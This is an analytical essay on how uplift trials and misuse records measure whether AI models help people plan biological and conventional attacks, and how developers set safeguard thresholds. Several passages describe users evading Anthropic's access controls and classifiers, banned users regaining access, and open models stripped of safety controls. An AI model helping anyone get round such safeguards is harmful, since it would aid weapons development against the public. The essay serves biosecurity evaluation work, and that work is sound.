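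Righetti then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to complete the laboratory work within three months and helps people write attack plans that experts rate as satisfactory. The yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

The table gives Righetti's central values for three groups, without AI and then with it. The last column multiplies these values to give the expected number of people each year who would both try and be able to do the laboratory work.

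| Group | Number of people | Could do the laboratory work | Would try in a given year, per million | Expected number who try and could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.009 → 0.018 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.006 → 0.13 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.002 → 0.04 |

The total in the table rises about elevenfold. The full model, which also allows for people who are caught and releases that fail, gives an increase of about sevenfold. Part of the rise in the table comes from the assumption that AI doubles the share of people without doctorates who try, which no uplift trial could confirm or refute. Without that assumption, the total in the table would rise about sixfold.

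Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly probability with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals the central estimate without AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower median estimates of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it.

The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected a hypothetical laboratory gain to increase risk by less than it does in Righetti's model. But the survey question also covered accidental outbreaks, and novices' laboratory skills would have little effect on many of those.

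No trial has found a gain of 10 percentage points in end-to-end laboratory work. In Active Site's trial, which used a harmless virus, the upper limit for the gain was 6.9 points. But that trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models give better advice than the models used in the trial.

### Novices or experts

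Science graduates contribute most of the added risk in Righetti's model, and they resemble the people Active Site recruited, which supports the focus on novices. Many researchers think that focus is a mistake because the people most likely to succeed are trained.

The argument for worrying about novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose that one person in a million would kill millions of people if given the chance. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 Americans with biology doctorates. Novices with intent would then outnumber experts with intent by 1,500 to one, so experts would be the greater threat only if each was more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

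That is hard to reach on a single laboratory task, but not over a long chain of stages. In the invented example with two kinds of attacker, the capable attackers were six times as likely as the others to pass each stage and nearly 8,000 times as likely to pass all five.

The numbers argument also depends on experts being no more likely than anyone else to want mass harm. In Righetti's central values without AI, biologists with doctorates are ten times as likely to try as science graduates, and 30 times as likely as the third group. Audrey Kurth Cronin (CTC Sentinel, 2022) expects the most significant new risks to come largely from knowledgeable insiders, state-backed proxies and people who experiment irresponsibly.

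Advocates of expert trials also argue that if experts are better at getting help from a model, they should be able to use a new capability before novices can, so a trial with novices would give a late warning. By the time novices succeed, people with partial training may have spent months or years using the same help to get past the problems that held them back.

It is plausible that experts gain first, but the evidence doesn't yet establish it. Gupta and colleagues list an early Anthropic trial of Claude 3 in which 30 experts, divided into three groups, showed no significant uplift. In Anthropic's later trials, trained biologists wrote better protocols with a model, but novices have also made large gains on written tasks. In Active Site's trial, prior biology experience did not noticeably change how much the models helped with cell culture, though no participant had much experience. Experts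 may gain less than novices on routine laboratory work because they can already do it. They would want help with what they can't do, which differs between experts.

The same variety makes expert trials hard to run. A researcher three years past a doctorate and a professor with 20 years in virology both count as experts. If a small trial divides such people unevenly between its groups, the difference in experience could hide an effect of the model or look like one.

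One proposed solution is a crossover design, which compares each expert with themselves. Each expert does one task with only the internet and another of similar difficulty with both the internet and a model. A randomly chosen half use the model first. If scores vary equally in both conditions, a crossover trial needs (1 − *ρ*)/2 times as many people as an ordinary trial for the same precision, where *ρ* is the correlation between a person's two scores. With a correlation of 0.8, ten experts would give the same precision as 100 in an ordinary trial. Researchers could also group the experts by years of experience.

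The weakness of this design is that people who use the model first may carry what they learned into the second task, which would make the internet alone look better than it is and the model less useful. Randomising the order balances ordinary practice effects but does not remove this problem. Laboratory tasks are also difficult to match, and two in a row could take months. The design suits shorter work, such as diagnosing a failed experiment, where an expert might want a model's help. For longer projects, it may be simpler to assign 100 experts at random to one group or the other, though recruiting that many may be difficult.

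## What recorded misuse can say about the missing outcome

Uplift trials end before anyone attacks. But people have used AI models in real weapons work outside the trials, and developers and police have records of some of it. If those records showed that attacks had succeeded because of AI, or failed despite it, they could supply some of the outcome data that trials lack.

The most detailed developer record is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology and six involving conventional weapons. These 11 cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the stronger Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases it had found, so they are not a typical sample of misuse.

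### Five cases in biology

All five biology cases involved working scientists, and in four of them Anthropic found links to a state or a military institute. The users had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions on Claude. The research was dual-use, meaning it could serve medicine or weapons.

| Research | Model | What Claude contributed, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a virus, planned at a military institute | Not stated | No help with the grant application, which a safety classifier blocked; later, editing of research write-ups |
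| How an animal virus adapts to mammals | Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 | Study planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks |
| How a family of viruses evades the immune system | Opus 5 | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| Cataloguing and optimising natural toxins, with a stated medical aim | Not stated | Help building the catalogue and the software |
| Redesigning toxins by computer for a national programme | Not stated | Help with several projects and their progress reports |

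In the second case, Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was limited and mainly clerical. But in the same account, Anthropic reports that the researcher used Claude to design studies and decide which experiments to prioritise, which few scientists would call clerical. In the third case, Claude helped substantially with a funding application, supplying the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. It is unknown whether anyone funded the application or did the experiments.

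Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It treats the cases as evidence that state-linked groups doing dual-use research evade its controls, and says they are not evidence that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer. It searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

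Accounts of the users' intent differ widely. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz reports that Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who saw the report before its release, called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes the scientists, without qualification, as using the models to develop such weapons.

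Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes a more cautious view from Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University. Koblentz points out that the pathogens are current public health threats, and that the US military also studies diseases that could endanger its troops. Evading Anthropic's controls might indicate a secret programme, or scientists who want the best tools for their careers. Koblentz would want to see publication records, funding and other evidence of a weapons programme before drawing a conclusion. We think Koblentz's reading is better, because Weber's depends on knowing the users' intent, and Anthropic says it doesn't know that.

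### Six cases involving conventional weapons

Intent is much clearer in the weapons cases. Four groups or individuals used Claude to develop software for weapons, and two others used it to buy goods or gather intelligence. Three of the six cases were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The users included a military researcher, someone probably working for a defence manufacturer, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, and a small team of Russian freelancers with ties to a university. Volz writes that context makes it clear the Yemeni case refers to the Houthi militia.

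Anthropic says the users developing weapons already had the relevant expertise and hardware. Claude mostly saved them labour. The Yemeni cell, for example, used it in place of software engineers.

That cell also came closest to an observable outcome. It test-fired a guided rocket, the test appears to have failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. The episode shows a group using a model to diagnose a failure, which planning trials don't measure, but it doesn't show whether Claude helped. Without Claude, the cell might have taken longer to reach its first test, or its rocket might have worked.

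In its chapter on cyberattacks, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm people cause with AI than without it, and judges this by speed, scale and depth. This definition is causal, like a trial's, but investigators have no control arm. They see what a user did with Claude and have to estimate what the same user would have done otherwise. They report that one Chinese user cut the time needed for technical documents, but nobody timed that user working without a model. Similarly, the one-hour grant application might have taken the scientist a month alone, or a few days with an old application to copy from.

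### How these users compare with trial participants

None of the 11 cases resembles Active Site's trial, which recruited beginners. Anthropic's own virology trials are closer to the biology cases, because trained biologists wrote protocols with and without Claude. But those biologists worked for at most four days on an assigned task. The scientists in the real cases chose their own questions, had institutional support, and in one case exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. No trial described so far is comparable to the weapons engineers' cases.

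This gives some support for running more trials with experts, but it is poor evidence that novices aren't trying. Anthropic considers open statements of harmful intent a sign that a user is not very sophisticated, and expects its safeguards to stop most such requests. If a classifier blocks their first question, beginners are unlikely to appear in case studies, even if there are many of them.

### Completed bombings in which the attacker used a chatbot

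Police and court records, unlike Anthropic's cases, include people who carried out an attack. At least three bombings in 2025 reportedly involved the use of a chatbot.

On 1 January 2025, a US Army special forces soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people, according to The Daily Beast's *Vegas Cybertruck Bomber Used ChatGPT to Plan Attack*. Reuters' *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say* (2025) reports that officials said the soldier had used ChatGPT to plan the explosion. The Washington Examiner's *Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT and other AI to help plan attack* (2025) lists questions about explosive targets, ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A search engine could probably have answered at least the question about fireworks.

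On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus died bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and four bystanders went to hospital. Prosecutors quoted by the Long Beach Post say that records from an AI chat application show Bartkus researching how to make powerful explosives more than three months before the attack. Three days after that research, an alleged accomplice arrived for a two-week stay, during which the two men ran experiments in a garage. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* accuses the accomplice of shipping and paying for large amounts of material.

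The chatbot was therefore one of several possible sources of help, and perhaps the least important. Officials did not name the program, according to the AI Incident Database. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025) reports that investigators could not confirm whether the bomb contained one suspected ingredient, which makes it hard to match the device to anything the chatbot wrote.

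The deadliest of the three was a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi on 10 November 2025. The Week (2026) reports that it killed 11 people and the bomber, who was a doctor and assistant professor. Indian investigators allege that another member of the group used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosive devices, according to Deccan Chronicle's *NIA*. But according to Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026), the chatbot questions were about rockets. The attack didn't use a rocket, so the chatbot's answers may have contributed nothing to the bomb.

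Officials have not shown in any of these cases that the attack would have failed, or done less harm, without the chatbot. That would be hard to show, because attackers can also find bomb-making instructions elsewhere. A fourth attacker, who struck New Orleans on the same day as the Las Vegas explosion, placed homemade bombs that matched instructional videos on public social media accounts, according to the Justice Department. The bombs did not detonate, but one failure isn't enough to tell whether a chatbot would have given him better instructions.

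As of early December, the public record appears to contain no completed bombing from 2026 with a reported chatbot role. Unfinished plots are more common. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's October 2026 analysis, *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, counts at least 11 plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. In one New York case, described in Newser's *With Help of AI, Man Built 7 Bombs in NYC Plot* (2025), prosecutors say a man built bombs with AI guidance and took them to Manhattan but never carried out the planned attack. AI's reported involvement can also be minor. In The Blaze's *Suspect consults ChatGPT after brother allegedly plants bomb*, the alleged questions were about helping the suspect flee the country after a bomb had already been planted at an air base.

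Organised groups also use chatbots. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said both main factions used AI for weapons support and tactical planning. Their accounts are recollections, without a comparison group, and Juelich says the group's use of AI "remains conventional". Advice can also harm the person who takes it. The Decoder reports that fighters used AI to learn to jump trenches on motorcycles, and that 18 died in training while eight made the jump.

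### What a list of cases leaves out

Even a complete list of successful attacks would not reveal uplift. Suppose police know of ten completed bombings, and the attackers used a chatbot in five of them. To learn whether the chatbots helped, the police would also need to know about failed attempts. The next table uses three invented sets of 40 failures.

| Failed attempts with a chatbot | Failed attempts without | Success rate with a chatbot | Success rate without | Risk ratio |
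|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 38% | 14% | 2.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |
| 32 | 8 | 14% | 38% | 0.35 |

The same ten bombings are compatible with chatbots nearly tripling the success rate, leaving it unchanged, or cutting it by almost two-thirds. As more people use chatbots for all kinds of tasks, a growing share of attackers will have used one, even if it makes no difference to them.

Records of failed attacks would still not show whether models help attackers, because attackers choose whether to use one. If less skilled attackers are more likely to use chatbots, a chatbot that helps them could appear to lower their chances of success. None of the real attackers took a trial's test either, so their cases can't show whether its scores predict attacks.

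Detection distorts the record further. Chat logs are evidence, so police may catch chatbot users earlier than people who learned from a friend, which would add to the recorded failures among chatbot users. Banning an account also ends the developer's record of what the user was doing. Nobody can count the banned user as a failed attacker, since the user may have had no harmful aim or may have carried on elsewhere. In the first biology case, the operator of the service that the scientists used regained access within days, and Anthropic later saw signs that the research had continued.

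Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and one of the Chinese weapons developers also ran a separate model on an internal network. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the model's developer can't see how it is used. Tech Against Terrorism, which put terrorism-related questions to 27 leading models, found that open models stripped of their safety controls complied with almost every request. That makes them an obvious choice for someone with harmful intent, so AI developers may be least able to see the most worrying users. The public record also depends on what AI developers choose to publish. Gounder notes that no US law required Anthropic to release its report.

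### What the absence of attacks can show

None of these records contains a mass-casualty biological attack carried out with AI help. A simple calculation called the rule of three shows how much evidence this absence provides that AI adds little to the risk.

Suppose there have been *n* independent attempts, each with the same probability *p* of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still compatible with *n* failures, at the 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

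(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 failed attempts, the chance of success per attempt is probably no more than 0.3%. After 100, the bound is 3%. The approximation is too high when *n* is very small. With ten attempts it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

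For biological attacks with AI help, nobody knows *n*, the number of attempts. An attempt would count only if someone used a model, seriously tried to cause mass harm, and failed for reasons other than a developer cutting off access. The five biology cases don't qualify, because the scientists may have had no harmful aim. If there have been 1,000 attempts, the absence of any success is strong evidence that a given attempt is unlikely to succeed. If there have been three, the exact upper bound on the chance of success is 63%, and if there have been none, the record is compatible with any chance of success, including 100%.

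Counting years instead of attempts avoids the unknown *n* but gives a very weak bound. If there are no attacks in *t* years, the upper limit is about 3/*t* attacks a year. If AI models have been good enough to matter for two years, the limit is 1.5 attacks a year, and almost everyone already believes the rate is lower than that. Righetti modelled epidemics started by small groups and estimated a yearly probability of about 1% with AI. Lowering the limit to that level would take 300 years without such an attack, and the AI models would have to stay the same throughout.

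The calculation also does not measure uplift by itself. Attacks of this kind were absent before chatbots too, so we would have to compare a low success rate with AI to an equally uncertain rate without it.

### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are frequent enough for some of these comparisons. In the same report, Anthropic describes intruders who used Claude to break into a software company and take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In another intrusion, attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. These attacks had real victims, and the records include times and amounts of stolen data.

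Researchers could use such records to check whether a trial's results predict real attacks. They could measure how much faster people break into practice networks with each of several models, then see whether groups using those models also move faster against real victims. With enough models and incidents, this would approach the pooled analysis that statisticians use to validate surrogate endpoints in medicine. Researchers could also treat bans as rough natural experiments by comparing a group's activity before and after it lost access.

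None of this would be as reliable as a randomised comparison, because attackers choose their models, defences change, and victims don't report every intrusion. Anthropic's claim that AI has "collapsed" the gap between state operations and individuals also rests on its investigators' judgement of how many skilled people such campaigns used to need. But researchers can correct mistaken estimates by studying many cyberattacks, which nobody can do for biological weapons.

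Even if a trial predicted cyberattacks well, we could infer little from it about trials in biology. In the theft of the 200 customers' data, AI agents did nearly all the work themselves, whereas a chatbot in a biology laboratory needs a person to do the physical work.

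## What decisions a trial result can support

Neither uplift trials nor records of misuse show how often an AI-assisted biological attack would succeed, so developers have to use partial evidence to decide what to do with a model. They may cite a trial to claim that the model is safe to release, that it needs stronger safeguards, or that it has changed the risk of an attack by some amount. A result can be good evidence for one of these claims and almost useless for another.

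### What each claim requires

A trial can support the claim that a model is safe to release only if it shows that any help the model gives is small for every kind of attacker the developer worries about, including trained ones. The participants also have to get about as much out of the model as an attacker would. Few trials could meet these conditions. A developer can instead argue that its safeguards keep attackers from getting the help, but that argument depends on tests of the safeguards.

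Safeguards can fail in ways that no uplift trial would reveal. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It has since raised its rating for that period to low, although the models were no more helpful than before. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company had discovered that its biological filters did not cover some 50,000 contractors for 11 months. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company now thinks other gaps are more likely.

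Justifying stronger safeguards takes much less evidence. The model only has to be possibly dangerous, and the harm the safeguards would probably prevent has to outweigh their drawbacks. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected is 50 times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. If the safeguards work, a developer should add them whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 2%. The chance can easily be that high even after a trial finds no significant effect.

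A numerical estimate of the change in risk needs the most evidence. Besides the size of the trial's effect, it requires estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, how they would do at the stages the trial left out, and whether the model would help at those stages. When Righetti converted a hypothetical trial result into a yearly probability of an epidemic, the top of the 90% range was almost 90 times the bottom. Anthropic says it is hard to translate its test results into how much Claude would help someone through a real project lasting months, because it doesn't know who the attackers would be, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and it can test only proxies for the dangerous tasks.

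### Reading a null result

Active Site's laboratory trial was a superiority trial, which tests whether people do better with a model. In such a trial, researchers start by assuming that the model makes no difference, then check whether the data contradict this. If the data don't, the model may still make a difference that the trial was too small to detect.

A trial's power is its chance of finding a significant difference if the true effect has a given size. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the LLM arm would finish the core tasks. With those rates, about 75 people per arm would give 90% power. But only 6.6% of the control arm finished. The researchers calculate that, at that rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

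Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. If the models had this effect, a trial of this size would still show no significant difference nearly two-thirds of the time. Detecting the effect with 90% power would take roughly 440 people per arm.

Once a trial's results are in, the confidence interval is more useful than the trial's power to detect an effect, because it shows which effects are compatible with the data. For the core tasks, the interval's upper limit of 6.9 percentage points is good evidence against the 21.6-point gain that the researchers had planned for. In relative terms, though, the models could still have multiplied the completion rate by up to 2.62.

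A trial that shows no effect has not necessarily ruled out a large one, because almost any trial will show no effect if it is small enough. Whether a trial ruled out a large effect depends on what counts as large, which someone has to decide before seeing the results.

### Setting an equivalence margin

To show that two treatments work equally well, medical researchers choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within it. An uplift trial can use the same method, but only the interval's upper limit matters for weapons risk, because a model that makes attackers less competent does not increase that risk.

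A margin should be based on the risk people are willing to accept. In Righetti's scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work, and the yearly probability of an epidemic rises by about 0.85 percentage points. Suppose a government would accept a rise of at most 0.2 points. If risk rises linearly with laboratory success, the margin is about 2.4 percentage points. This calculation is crude because the scenario also includes better planning and more attempts, but it makes the assumptions visible so that others can dispute them.

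The next table shows how many participants a trial would need for an 80% chance that the upper end of the 95% interval will fall below a given margin. The calculations assume that the model makes no difference and that 6.6% of each arm succeeds.

| Largest gain to ignore | People needed per arm | Did Active Site's trial rule out a larger gain? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | About 100 | Yes |
| 5 points | About 390 | No |
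| 2 points | About 2,400 | No |

Doubts about how realistic a trial is can greatly increase the number of participants it needs. A researcher who thinks real attackers would get twice as much help as students did should halve the margin, which roughly quadruples the number of participants.

Researchers can also state the margin as a ratio, which carries over better to a chain of later stages. With the same success rates, ruling out a doubling would take about 460 people per arm. But there is no agreement on which ratio matters. Anthropic chose 2.8 for scores on written plans. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator thezvi (2026) is not very worried by a figure like the 1.42 from the laboratory trial. Thezvi mainly fears a speed-up of tenfold or more, or a model that lets people do things they could not do at all before.

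A margin is also stricter than a pass mark, because the whole confidence interval must fall below it, not only the estimate. In Anthropic's planning trial, the ratios for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were both below 2.8, but Opus 4's confidence interval extended above it. For Sonnet 4, the upper end of the interval was about 2.6 on the most favourable reading of the published figures and about 5.3 on the least favourable. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 with its lighter protections, and the trial supports that decision only if the favourable reading is correct.

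A badly run trial makes it easier to support a claim that a model is harmless, because contamination and half-hearted use of the model both push the estimated effect towards zero. In a superiority trial, the same flaws would count against the researchers' hypothesis.

A trial can guard against misreading a null result by including a third arm that receives help known to work, such as lessons from an experienced technician in the same harmless tasks. If this group does much better than the group with only the internet, the trial was able to detect useful help. If it does no better, a null result for the model is only weak evidence that the model doesn't help. No published uplift trial appears to have included such an arm.

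The results of even a well-run trial with a narrow interval would apply only to users and models like those tested. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk.

### Reading a small positive result

Small trials that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. Suppose a model raises scores on a rubric by half a standard deviation, and a trial has ten people in each arm. To be significant at the usual level, the observed difference would have to be about 0.94 standard deviations, nearly twice the true effect. Fewer than one in five such trials would reach significance, and every one that did would greatly overstate the model's effect. Readers who saw only the significant results would therefore overestimate how much the model helps.

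The direction of the effect is more reliable, especially when several trials agree. In each of Anthropic's controlled trials of written plans and protocols for which average scores were published, people with a model scored higher on average than people without one. But these trials are not fully independent, because Anthropic ran them all and some used similar tasks and rubrics.

To show whether a real effect brought anyone closer to a workable plan, reports should give the number of fatal errors in each arm and the results for each participant. They should also say how the researchers assigned people to arms and whether the graders knew who had used a model. A grader who recognises a chatbot's style may score the answer differently.

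A small positive result is often enough to justify stronger safeguards, because the safeguards are worth having even if the true effect is half as large. But it is a poor basis for a numerical estimate of risk, especially when the result is a ratio of average scores.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI have decided

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the company's policy, defines the lower one, CB-1, as an AI model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, make or obtain and use existing weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons, which could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. For CB-2, Anthropic worries mainly about better-resourced groups, including teams with expert support.

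Anthropic first applied its stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These include real-time classifiers, payments of up to $45,000 to outsiders who find serious weaknesses, and tighter security against model theft. Trusted users, such as vetted life scientists, can get exemptions from the classifiers.

*How to solve AI biosecurity* says the 2.53-fold uplift in the planning trial triggered these protections, but that ratio was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. Anthropic also had evidence from experts who questioned the model at length. They saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, though they also found critical errors. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic as calling the decision "precautionary and provisional" and saying it was made because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". If Anthropic had used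 only the trial's threshold, it could have left the protections off.

Anthropic now requires ASL-3 protections for any model at least about as capable as Opus 4, and judges capability mainly with automated tests. In February 2026 it said that it reserved the more expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might not need the protections. This is a sensible way to save money, but it means the trials are now used to justify less caution about weaker models. That is harder than justifying caution about the strongest models, because it requires ruling out a harmful effect.

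By August 2026, Anthropic held that its models might give significant uplift to the threat actors it worries about but had not reached the higher threshold. It had also reworded that threshold, which, according to The Next Web, used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors develop new weapons and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The change matters because Anthropic believes that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds much like the old wording.

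Thezvi accepts expert substitution as the main scenario but worries that the new wording leaves out other ways a model could help. He also objects to the habit of revising thresholds as models approach them. He expects a developer to move a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act anyway if a model is plainly dangerous without crossing it. On this view, the developer relies on its own judgement in both cases, and a trial result is one input to that judgement. Moving a threshold can be reasonable when researchers learn that the old one measured the wrong thing, but a developer that does so just before a release also benefits from the change.

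OpenAI's equivalent of CB-1 is the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for when to add safeguards. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* describes it as "meaningful counterfactual assistance to novice actors", meaning help they would not otherwise have had. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected its next generation of models to reach that level. This was a forecast, and OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 had found no significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons.

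BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how major developers released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The developers did not wait for a trial to demonstrate harm.

The clearest example of precaution came later, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that skilled attackers can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, so it is hard to block one without the other. No uplift trial could have supported such a broad limit, because most of the blocked questions were presumably harmless. Students and scientists lost access to those answers. A trial that ruled out important help on some topics could have restored some of that access by showing where the model could answer safely.

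Thresholds as broad as CB-1 and CB-2 also give little guidance to a developer whose model falls between them. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping both as red lines and adding warning levels that a model reaches when it removes a particular obstacle, even if nobody has shown that it helps with a whole attack. Laboratory trials suit this proposal fairly well because they have produced clearer results for single tasks than for a full workflow, and a warning level could require a modest response to each single-task result. The difficulty is choosing obstacles that actually stop attackers.

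### Righetti's five lessons

Luca Righetti drew five lessons from the laboratory trial in a February 2026 post for METR. The first is that long trials don't fit commercial release schedules, because a company typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti therefore proposes running trials twice a year, separately from the fast tests of each release, with each trial covering several models.

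Two trials a year would still leave developers relying on old results. Active Site's trial began in June 2025, and its results appeared nearly eight months later. If a new trial began every six months and took as long as Active Site's to report, the latest result would always concern models from eight to 14 months earlier. Righetti thinks that experienced teams could work faster. Another suggestion is a continuous trial that keeps recruiting people as new models come out, for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence.

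Skilled staff for trials, especially people who can run operations, are harder to find than money. Righetti points out that models now beat most benchmarks within months, which limits how much developers can save by reusing a benchmark instead of running a trial. AI companies could pool money for trials, or government AI safety institutes could run them. Two trials a year, at the $1.9 million that Active Site's trial cost, would come to $3.8 million, a small sum for the leading developers.

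Righetti's third lesson is that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now, even though these are much harder to run. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* similarly asks Anthropic to expand its tests with people and develop new CB-2 tests with outside organisations.

The fourth is that trials should be one source of evidence among several. Righetti calls them perhaps "first among equals". A trial measures a model's capabilities together with its users' skill at getting help from it, so it may understate the risk if users later improve. Policymakers should therefore see the full methods, along with predictions recorded before the results. The predictions help show whether a result should change anyone's mind, because a null result that everyone expected is less informative than one that surprised most experts, as Active Site's did.

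Developers should build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them. Righetti distinguishes when to start developing a safeguard from when it has to work reliably. Recent classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that waits for an alarming trial will have no safeguard ready when the result arrives. Using safeguards early also gives the company time to reduce false alarms, which annoy scientists with legitimate questions.

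This last proposal most affects what a trial needs to establish. If a working safeguard already exists, a developer can switch it on after weak evidence of uplift and relax it if later trials are reassuring. Without one, acting on weak evidence would mean delaying the release, so the developer would have a strong incentive to demand more proof.

### The analogy with confirmatory trials

Righetti's plan resembles accelerated approval for drugs. A developer would release a model after benchmarks and other quick tests, as a drug company may sell a drug after showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint. A later uplift trial would serve as the confirmatory trial. If the trial showed that the model helped people more than expected, the developer would tighten the model's safeguards or withdraw it.

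The comparison is useful for models that run only on the developer's computers. The developer can change these models' safeguards for every user at once, which is easier than recalling pills from pharmacies. But an uplift trial confirms much less than a drug company's follow-up, because it can show only whether benchmark results predict success in the laboratory, not whether laboratory success predicts an attack.

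Uplift trials also differ from drug trials in the result the developer wants. A drug company has to show that its drug helps patients, so a small or careless confirmatory trial is likely to count against the drug. An AI developer hopes to find that its model does not help attackers. If its safeguards can stay as they are unless the trial finds a significant effect, a small and careless trial is the easiest to pass. A confirmatory trial for AI would need a margin fixed in advance, and the developer would have to tighten its safeguards unless the trial ruled out any effect larger than that margin.

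Someone also has to enforce the rule, as the FDA can for drugs. AI developers have mostly set their own thresholds and decided when to run a trial. Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework in June under which the developers of the most capable models would test for biological weapons risk, publish their findings and answer to a government agency that could act on the results. Such an agency could require follow-up trials, but it would need its own experts to judge whether a null result was convincing.

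The analogy fails for models whose weights are public. Anyone can keep a copy, so the developer cannot withdraw the model or strengthen its safeguards after a bad result. Users can also remove its original safeguards. Righetti says that the plan works only where release decisions are meaningfully reversible. The plan also fails if the danger between trials is intolerably high or the wait for the next trial is too long.

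The risk a model adds depends heavily on whether the problem can be fixed. In Righetti's epidemic scenario, a model raises the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. With those figures, if the developer fixes the problem after six months, the model adds about 0.4 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic. If nobody can fix it and nothing else changes, the model adds about eight points over ten years.

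Developers of open models need strong evidence before release. Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, ran an uplift trial for Llama 3. *AI and biological risk* reports that Meta found no significant uplift in planning a biological or chemical attack, either for people with no formal training or for people with some training and practical experience. The developer of a closed model could treat a null result like this as provisional, but releasing an open model is permanent, so the confidence interval matters more than the absence of a significant effect.

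The closest substitute for a confirmatory trial would be to delay releasing the model's weights. A developer could first offer the model only through its own service, run a laboratory trial, and publish the weights if the trial ruled out effects above the margin. The trial would have to use a version without safeguards, since attackers would soon have one after release. Even then, it could test the model only with the tools and training methods available at the time, and people could go on improving their copies for years afterward.
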